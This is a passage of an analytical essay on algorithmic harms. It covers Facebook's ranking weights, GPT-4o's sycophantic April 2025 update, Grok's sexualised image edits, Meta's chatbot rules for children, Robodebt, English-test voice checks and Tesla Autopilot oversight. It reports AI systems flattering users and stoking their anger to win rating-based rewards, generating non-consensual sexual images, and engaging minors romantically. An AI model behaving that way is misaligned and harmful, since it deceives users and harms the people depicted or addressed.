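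These are the parties' own accounts, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their tone. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. This is weaker evidence still, because the period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of the rise.

Facebook's research on its own data is stronger evidence. By the summer of 2018, many users said in its surveys that their feeds had got worse. Data scientists later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and in 2019 they found a similar pattern among posts that attracted angry reactions.

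Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that press coverage had singled out anger when "love" carried the same weight and got 11 billion clicks a week, against 429 million for anger. That is a fair criticism of any claim that Facebook set out to reward anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes a similar complaint and proposes a headline about unintended consequences. But the totals don't show which posts gained from the weights. A post needs only a few dozen angry reactions to rank above the posts around it, and those reactions were concentrated on the posts that Facebook's staff worried about most.

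Facebook lowered the value of reactions in stages. Merrill and Oremus report a cut from five likes to four in 2018, although the *Journal* gives five for that year's MSI formula. In 2020 the value fell to one and a half likes. That September the company reduced "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. In the invented example, the September weights would give the photograph 310 points and the insult 490, if comments were still worth 30 points. The insult would stay ahead as long as it had at least ten comments, so changing one signal's weight may not change the ranking.

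One of Facebook's problems was closer to a defect than a misdirected goal. The company tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but it had not set a maximum score. Most posts scored a few hundred, while a few scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top. Capping the scores would have fixed this without changing what Facebook wanted people to see.

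Facebook's leadership resisted other changes. The formula gave extra weight to posts that it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this boost for civic and health information after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed going further. According to her memo that April, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

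That decision makes the case hard to classify. When Facebook introduced the formula, the spread of divisive content was probably an unwanted side effect. By April 2020 its leaders had been told about the problem, and they would reduce it further only if the metric was protected. When people keep an objective after learning that it causes harm, the objective starts to become morally questionable. Facebook's objective had moved only partly in that direction, because the company had already made some changes by then.

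The documents also show that Facebook had a second purpose, to stop a decline in commenting and posting. The formula did quite well by that standard, since it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. How misspecified the objective was therefore depends on which purpose one takes as the real one.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that claim, saying that any optimisation would be exploited in some ways and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the problems.

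### A chatbot that flattered its users

Facebook's ranking chose among posts that people had written, but a chatbot's objective can shape the text itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

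In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

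OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how a small change could matter. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, the scores are:

Honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 40 per cent it scores 6.8 and the other reply scores 6.6, while at 45 per cent it scores 6.65 and the other scores 6.8. A developer could therefore increase the weight several times without changing which reply wins, until a further increase reverses the result.

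OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and the first group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

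The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and then do well in a test that uses those ratings. The test therefore had the same error as the objective (E in the formula).

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes to its process:

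- tests for sycophancy before each release;
- power to block a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the A/B results look good;
- more weight on the judgement of people who try the model by hand;
- an optional trial phase for some users before general release;
- more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

The most useful of these is probably the power to block a release, because in April a favourable number outweighed the testers' doubts. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than an immediate rating, since people have time to find out whether the advice was good. But a person may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees.

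This is a clearer case of a misspecified objective than Facebook's because OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. But the evidence is more limited in other ways. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and neither account includes a figure for how much more often the new model flattered people.

### A schedule with no term for the worker

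An objective can also go wrong by leaving something out. The Starbucks scheduling software discussed by Hoffmann and by Scott and Yampolskiy could match staffing to demand accurately and still give workers erratic shifts, because its objective included the savings but not the effect on workers' lives. That objective was misspecified only if managers had not foreseen the effect.

In a hypothetical example, a coffee shop can give a barista one of two rosters, each with 24 hours of work at $15 an hour. The first has three fixed eight-hour shifts and leaves her idle for two hours, which wastes $30 in wages. The second has six short shifts that change every week and leaves her idle for 40 minutes, which wastes $10. Software that minimizes only the shop's costs will choose the second and save $20. If the irregular shifts cost her another $60 in childcare and bus fares, she and the shop together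 are $40 worse off.

In the same formula, if V is the shop's savings minus the harm to the worker, and U is the savings alone, then the error E is the harm to the worker. This error is largest for the most erratic rosters, which also follow customer demand most closely. Better demand forecasts could therefore make the problem worse.

Starbucks could have put a price on irregular hours, but someone would have had to decide how much a barista's evening is worth. A simpler solution is a rule the software must follow, such as a minimum notice period for every shift. The software would then look for savings only among rosters that meet the rule.

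### What auditors need to see

An auditor who has data on both U and V can measure the gap between them. In the care-management study, a researcher with only the risk scores could have found that 17.7 per cent of the automatically selected patients were Black, but not whether that was too few. With scores and costs, she would have found the algorithm close to unbiased. She needed the medical records to find that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, and the training target to explain why.

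Obermeyer and colleagues point out that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, so researchers often have to test them from outside and guess at the cause of any disparity. Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health, and had signed no confidentiality agreement limiting what they could report. They could not publish the patients' records for privacy reasons, so they released their code and an artificial dataset for others to check.

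An audit can't establish what a developer intended, and its result depends on how the auditor measures V. Obermeyer and colleagues addressed the second problem by checking several measures of illness. The results all pointed in the same direction, which is more convincing than a result from any one measure.

Companies can also change the objective for some users and compare the results, which auditors usually can't do. An internal Facebook plan called *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* proposed a month-long test of three changes to ranking in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. Each change would apply to 1 per cent of users, with another 1 per cent as a comparison group. One of the changes would remove the boost for posts likely to be reshared further. Unlike complaints from political parties, an experiment like this can separate the effect of the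 ranking from that of an election or a riot.

Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents that made this work public. Gizmodo, which published some of them, called the view they give "unfiltered, if fragmented". The documents are good evidence of what staff found and told their managers, but outsiders can't rerun the analyses. The same is true of OpenAI's accounts. Of the cases here, only the care-management algorithm has been measured by people with no stake in the result.

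### Better measures and greater pressure

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that choosing a better target can fix biases caused by the choice of target, without new statistical methods. The 84 per cent reduction supports this, as does Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions, which reduced harmful content without measurably reducing activity.

The pessimistic view is that every measure fails under enough pressure, because each new measure has errors of its own and a system that searches hard enough will find them. Facebook, for example, once counted a single-character comment as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed until the company stopped counting them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a poorly specified objective could make an AI system far more capable than today's dangerous even without malice,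 but they caution that research on specification errors in existing systems does not establish a probability of extinction.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether the things being measured change in response to the measure. The care-management algorithm's errors were already in the data, and patients did not alter their illnesses to suit it, so an auditor could find the errors once and a developer could remove most of them. Publishers, however, changed their posts to suit Facebook, and training changed GPT-4o's replies to suit its users' ratings. In both cases the measure was reasonable for the posts or replies that existed when somebody chose it, but became worse as new ones appeared.

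The difference is one of degree. If hospitals were paid for each chronic condition they recorded, they would have a reason to record more, and the improved target for care management might also need replacing.

A better measure is therefore always useful, but where people or models can adapt to it, its makers also need to limit how much they rely on it. They can cap the weight of any one signal, set rules that no gain in score can override, and judge the system by evidence that wasn't used in its training. Keeping that evidence separate is the hardest of these to sustain. For example, OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy will become less informative if its developers adjust each model until it passes.

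## Morally questionable objectives: evidence from inquiries, leaks and enforcement

An audit helps people who did not know what their system was doing, but it helps less when the people who set the objective already know and want the system to keep running. Critics then have to establish what those people knew and intended.

### Three grounds for objecting

An objective can be questionable on three grounds, and each needs different proof.

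- *It is unlawful.* The proof is a law that applied at that time and place, and a record of what the system did. Motive may affect only the penalty.
- *It aims at harm.* The harm is what the system delivers when it works. The product and its advertising are often proof enough.
- *It accepts a known harm for gain.* Someone has to show that the decision-makers knew of the harm by a certain date, stood to gain and went ahead. That nearly always takes internal documents.

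The European Union's AI Act illustrates the first ground. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, listed in Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). They include using webcams to detect employees' emotions and using skin colour or social media activity to rank people's likelihood of welfare fraud. An employer in the EU who uses webcams to read staff emotions has an unlawful objective, even if he means well.

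### Apps that undress people

"Nudification" apps generate a realistic nude image of a person from an ordinary photograph of them clothed. Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide. The figure shows that the market is large, although it counts downloads rather than victims, and one person may install several apps.

Hoffmann's "harm by design" fits these apps well, because developer and user usually want the same thing. If an app exists to undress whoever is in the picture, its purpose is enough to show that its makers intend the result, without evidence such as leaked emails. A few users may upload pictures of themselves, or of someone who has agreed, so the objection depends on consent.

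Euronews noted in May 2026 that EU law had dealt with such images only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. A specific ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

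### Grok and the missing safeguards

Grok is a harder case because Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, built it as a general-purpose chatbot. It also runs inside Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok photographs of real people, including children, with a short written request and get back undressed or sexualised versions.

The scale is uncertain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher. The group counted sexualised images of people who looked like children, and some of those may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.

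AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied posts from the week ending 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81 per cent showed people who appeared to be women and 2 per cent people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so the 2 per cent figure is rough.

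X held users responsible. It said through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk accused the British authorities of looking for an excuse to censor. If X is right that users were responsible, this was misuse, in which only the user intends harm.

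Vergnolle argues that the company either never built the safeguards or removed them, in favor of speed, edginess and market value. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

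This is good evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence that anyone knowingly accepted the harm, because a company that wrongly believes a risk is small will also understaff the team that deals with it. A message showing that someone with authority learned what Grok was producing and chose not to stop it would prove acceptance. Such messages may still emerge, because in January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal Grok documents until the end of the year, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported.

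X can less easily claim ignorance after 5 January, when the British regulator Ofcom contacted it about the images. xAI restricted the standalone Grok app that month to stop people generating images of real people in revealing clothes. But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Either the restrictions were badly made, which is a defect, or the company was content with partial ones.

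Regulators have not decided which. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In October, Ofcom said it was still determining whether X had complied with the law. It also said it could not investigate how people created illegal images in the standalone app, because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. The Commission's investigation of X, which also began in January, was still open in early December.

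The EU's new ban partly avoids the problem of intent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the provisional deal bars companies from putting a system on the market for the purpose of creating such images, or without reasonable measures to prevent them. The purpose rule covers the undressing apps. For a product like Grok, a regulator could rely on the missing safeguards without having to prove intent.

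Fines for breaking the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The ban had little visible effect that day. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reported that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU still accessible, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators.

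### Coupang's search rankings

Coupang, a large South Korean online retailer, sells its own goods and runs a marketplace for other sellers. In June 2024, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, announced that Coupang had manipulated its search rankings. The commission found that at least 64,250 of Coupang's own-brand or directly sold products had stayed at the top of search results between February 2019 and July 2023, KED Global reported.

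According to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine*, the Korea Fair Trade Commission concluded that Coupang had raised the scores of chosen products or placed them at the top regardless of the actual search results, and had used reviews written by employees to make its own brands look better than they were. The commission fined the company 162.8 billion won, about $109 million at the June 2026 exchange rate, and ordered it to stop.

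If the findings are right, Coupang almost certainly meant to favour the products to which it gave extra points. The dispute is over whether it was entitled to do so. The company said that supermarkets also put their own brands in prominent places, and that its own brands made up only 5 per cent of its sales, Asia Business Daily reported. It also described its ranking as a service that recommends fast, good and affordable products.

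The 5 per cent figure addresses only part of the charge, because the KFTC's count included other companies' brands that Coupang bought and resold. The supermarket comparison is stronger, but it fails if shoppers think a high position in search results means a product is popular or relevant. Few would assume that about a product's place on a supermarket shelf. The staff reviews would make that belief more likely, and arranging shelves involves nothing equivalent.

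Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties* reported that the Seoul High Court partly granted Coupang's request to suspend the sanctions during its appeal. The appeal was still in progress in June 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* that the two sides were arguing over whether rankings should reflect a platform's business judgement or a product's objective quality.

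OECD's *Coupang Fined for Algorithm Manipulation in South Korea* (2024), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, already classes the case as an AI incident on the grounds that the ruling and fine confirm the harm. If the court cancels the penalty, that reasoning will no longer hold, although the decision will not change how the products were ranked.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

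In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

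Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy.

The document is unusually direct evidence because its written rules show what Meta was willing to let its chatbots do. The rules permitted flirting with children, but nothing in the published passages suggests that Meta wanted it to happen, so the relevant question is whether Meta accepted a known harm for gain. The approvals suggest that it knew of the harm, though a lawyer can approve 200 pages without reading every example. The rules don't specify what Meta hoped to gain.

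In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that the state of New Mexico had filed in court in its lawsuit against the company over the safety of children on its platforms. In these messages, safety staff objected to building companion chatbots capable of romantic conversation with minors, and employees said Mark Zuckerberg had decided not to add certain parental controls. Meta said the state had picked documents selectively. The messages are also second-hand evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons, since they are employees' descriptions of what he decided.

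In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. It announced parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. These changes give some support to Stone's claim that the rules were a mistake, but the support is weaker because Meta began them only after reporters contacted it.

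The US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties, but that case mainly concerned the dangers of Facebook and Instagram. No court has ruled on the chatbot standards.

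### Robodebt

Critics of Coupang and Meta had to work from outside the companies or rely on documents that others chose to release. The inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, could compel ministers and officials to hand over their files and testify. The scheme used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, a government computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If people did not explain a difference, the system divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt.

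Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so the method works only for people who earn the same amount all year. In a simplified example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit and correctly reports no income.

| Each fortnight | Working (13 fortnights) | Unemployed (13 fortnights) |
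|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $150 |

She earned $26,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been due 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150. The system therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, three-quarters of the benefit she received. Her true debt is zero, but she may need payslips from years earlier to prove it. People who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was applied to.

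The arithmetic was correct, and the software did what officials had asked, so this was not a coding defect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that several officials had known that average income was not a reasonable guide to fortnightly income. If officials had believed it was, this would have been a misspecified objective.

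In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages to raise debts was not consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the department thought new legislation was necessary. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said that no new legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

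Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. She found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the promised savings depended on averaging. Campbell had called the omission an oversight. Morrison rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated.

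On the commission's account, then, Campbell knew about the problem, while Morrison had enough information to ask about it but failed to. Referring only to "the government's intent" would hide that difference. Officials also had later chances to stop the scheme. The commission found that in 2017 they misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating it. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department left it as a draft.

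The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. In a later class action, a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation on top of an earlier settlement.

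Robodebt is the best documented of these cases, mainly because of the commission's legal powers. A company that received similar advice from its lawyers could probably keep it confidential, so the lack of such evidence elsewhere doesn't mean other organisations were better informed or more honest.

### Weapons that work as intended

Military targeting systems fit Hoffmann's "harm by design" more plainly than any marketplace, because people get hurt when the systems work properly. The law of armed conflict can still permit their use, but it forbids attacks on civilians and strikes expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.

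In such cases, the fact that a system is meant to harm people does not settle whether its objective is wrong. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about a tenth of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and that early in the war officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools to help analysts.

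If the officers are right, as many as 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The strongest objection is then to the errors and civilian deaths that commanders accepted in advance, not so much to the aim of finding militants. A system that shoots down missiles heading for a ship is also built to destroy things, but it doesn't raise these concerns.

Hoffmann would prohibit only intended harms that society does not accept. For defence and policing, she suggests limiting harm to what is necessary through clear rules, named responsibilities and independent bodies with the power to investigate. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what society accepts, particularly when the people at risk live in another country.

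### Who decides that an objective is wrong

A critic could say that this category reflects only the morals of whoever does the classifying. Yampolskiy similarly noted that two societies may each consider the other's well-built AI malevolent. Coupang and its regulator disagree about whether the company's ranking is a recommendation or deception, and neither description is a measurement.

Anyone, whatever their moral views, can check whether an objective was lawful, whether the people affected agreed to it, and whether those who set it hid it.

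| Case | Was it lawful? | Did those affected agree? | Did its setters conceal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing apps | Banned in the EU from December 2026 | Usually not | Often not; many advertise |
| Grok's image edits | Under investigation | No | X's risk reports left Grok out |
| Coupang's ranking | Not according to the regulator; appeal pending | No | Yes, according to the regulator |
| Meta's chatbot rules | No ruling on the rules | Children cannot meaningfully consent | Internal until Reuters published them |
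| Robodebt | No | No | Yes, according to the Royal Commission |
| Military targeting | Depends on the target and the expected civilian harm | No | Usually secret |

These checks leave less room for opinion, but they don't remove it. Legality depends on the date and the country. An undressing app that broke no specific EU ban on 1 December 2026 broke one the next day, although its code and its victims were the same. Whether people consented distinguishes these systems from an app that edits its user's own photograph, but hardly distinguishes them from each other. Consent is also the wrong test for a tax inspector or a soldier, who may act lawfully against people who object.

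Concealment is evidence that people expected an objection. The officials who kept any mention of averaging out of the Cabinet proposal could not easily claim later that they had thought it uncontroversial. But armies also keep secrets from enemies, and companies from competitors, so the strength of this evidence depends on who was deceived and what they would have done with the truth. Here the officials deceived Cabinet, which could have rejected the scheme or changed the law.

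The checks can also give the wrong answer. The Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which Scott and Yampolskiy listed as a failure, may be lawful where it runs. A program that helps people in the same country evade censorship may be illegal, and its makers have to hide it. Someone who judged by legality and concealment would object to the second program and accept the first. Judging by consent gives the opposite result, because people choose to install the program that evades censorship but have no choice about the one that imposes it. Anyone who prefers consent to legality here is making a moral judgement and should record it as one.

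## Supervisors who stop checking: evidence from accidents and reviews

Even a lawful, well-built system with a sensible objective will make some mistakes. Organisations usually rely on a person to catch them, but that person often misses them, even when she could do the task well herself.

### Why capable people miss errors

Suppose the triage tool badly misranks one patient in 100, and a nurse needs a minute to check each ranking. She finds an error about every hour and forty minutes. If the developers improve the tool until it misranks one patient in 1,000, she finds an error about every 17 hours of checking. Each improvement gives her less reason to check, so automation complacency develops even among diligent staff.

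Patients may still be better off. The old tool made 100 errors per 10,000 patients. If the nurses caught 80 of them, 20 reached patients. The new tool makes 10, and if the nurses now catch only 2, 8 reach patients. The hospital's record has improved, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate, even though its nurses have become much worse at checking.

Hoffmann distinguishes people "in the loop", who make each decision with a machine's advice, from people "on the loop", who watch a machine act and step in when necessary. The safety driver in a self-driving test car is on the loop. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, so those on the loop are especially prone to complacency.

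*Anchoring bias* is the tendency to treat the machine's answer as a starting point and not move far enough from it. A nurse may review every case in a queue but see the tool's ranking as she does so. On her own, she might put a breathless man second. The tool puts him ninth, and she settles on sixth. With automation bias, she would have accepted the tool's ranking and left him ninth.

Some people notice an error and still let it stand, because disagreeing takes time or exposes them to blame. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Trust affects it, but so does the wish to save effort or avoid risk, so people can rely too much on a machine they don't trust.

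People can stop checking an AI's work without having lost the skill to check it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who gave a court a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Law students learn early on to look up a case, so the lawyers could almost certainly have checked.

### Voice checks on English tests

Britain required many foreign students to pass an approved English test, such as the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), run by the American non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC broadcast footage of organised cheating at two test centres, where stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates. ETS then used voice-recognition software to search for the same voice under different names, and two trained listeners independently checked each match. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, cancelled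 visas based on the results.

Hoffmann considers this a striking failure of oversight. By her account, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious, which alone should have alarmed the reviewers, yet they classified more than half of the flagged recordings as invalid. She thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced them.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives different figures. The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests worldwide, or 88 per cent. The listeners confirmed 58 per cent of those matches and rejected the rest because they had some doubt. The 97 per cent is the share of UK tests that ETS finally classified as "invalid" (58 per cent) or "questionable" (39 per cent). A test could be questionable just because many others at the same centre were invalid.

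The listeners rejected 24,729 of the software's matches, so they were not simply deferring to it, but they may still have been inaccurate. In 2016 an expert for the Home Office assumed that the software had the same 2 per cent error rate as in a pilot with another ETS test, and reasoned that such strict listeners would have reduced false accusations to well under 1 per cent. But the 42 per cent rejection rate could also mean that the software produced far more false matches than in the pilot. An expert for the National Union of Students had suggested error rates of 1 to 20 per cent for the software and up to 30 per cent for human checkers. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

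Having two listeners also helps less if both know what the machine found. If each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If knowing the machine's result leads them to make mistakes on the same recordings, both could be wrong on as many as 20 per cent. ETS could have measured this by mixing in pairs of recordings that it knew came from different people, but it ran no pilot or control group for this test.

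The Home Office's failure to check is much clearer. In 2014 it sent five civil servants to the United States, none of them an expert in the technology, and then revoked visas for two years before seeking an expert opinion. These officials had never been able to judge voice evidence, so this was not a case of deskilling. The department also didn't investigate anomalies, such as the 100 people with invalid speaking tests who had scored too low to study in Britain, which is odd if fluent stand-ins had taken the tests for them. In *English language tests for overseas students* (2019), the Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for acting quickly on imperfect evidence and slowly on signs that innocent people had been caught up, and told it to address its "lack of curiosity".

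By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, although some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid or questionable results won about 40 per cent of their first-level appeals, mostly on human rights grounds. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. The appellant had proved their innocence in 17 per cent of these, and the department had failed to prove cheating in 57 per cent.

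Courts and parliamentarians have disagreed about the evidence ever since. In 2016 the tribunal in *SM and Qadir* found "multiple frailties" in the evidence and ruled that the Home Office had not proved two appellants dishonest. A cross-party parliamentary group, the APPG on TOEIC, went further in July 2019 and called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022).

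The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. After hearing experts on both sides, the tribunal found no good reason to doubt that the process generally identified cheats accurately. It excluded the parliamentary group's report because of parliamentary privilege, but admitted what three experts had told the group. The Home Office's guidance for caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), quotes the tribunal calling the voice checks "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". In a later case, the Upper Tribunal (2024) again upheld ETS's process.

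In June 2026 the High Court ruled in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), a claim by three people who were suing the department after winning their appeals. The court barred the Home Office from again accusing two of them of fraud, and a supplementary ruling removed passages from its defence that hinted at the same accusation, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences* (2026). The ruling rests on issue estoppel, which stops a party from reopening a point a court has already decided against it. The court did not decide whether the voice checks were reliable.

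This is good evidence that a ministry acted on a machine's output without being able to assess it, but weak evidence that the listeners were biased. The tribunals had confidence in the process, but it could still have treated many individuals unjustly. If ETS was wrong about 1 per cent of the 33,663 UK tests it classed as invalid, it made more than 330 false accusations.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to supervise. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into crashes involving Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency analysed crashes and tested both the cars and how well they kept drivers engaged.

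ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that NHTSA looked at roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and that they could easily misuse it in situations it might not handle. Verdict reported that 13 of the crashes were fatal. Hoffmann adds that in many cases Autopilot returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres in a second. A driver waiting for the car's warning had almost no chance of avoiding the crash, although one watching the road might have seen the hazard much earlier.

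The Associated Press (2024) reported that Tesla tells owners the car cannot drive itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. This warning makes drivers responsible without improving their ability to monitor the car. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, and accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". "Misuse" here means relying on automation too much, as Parasuraman and Riley use the term.

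The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended the feature for any driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, about 99 per cent, had received the remedy by January 2026. The figure does not measure how many drivers now watch the road.

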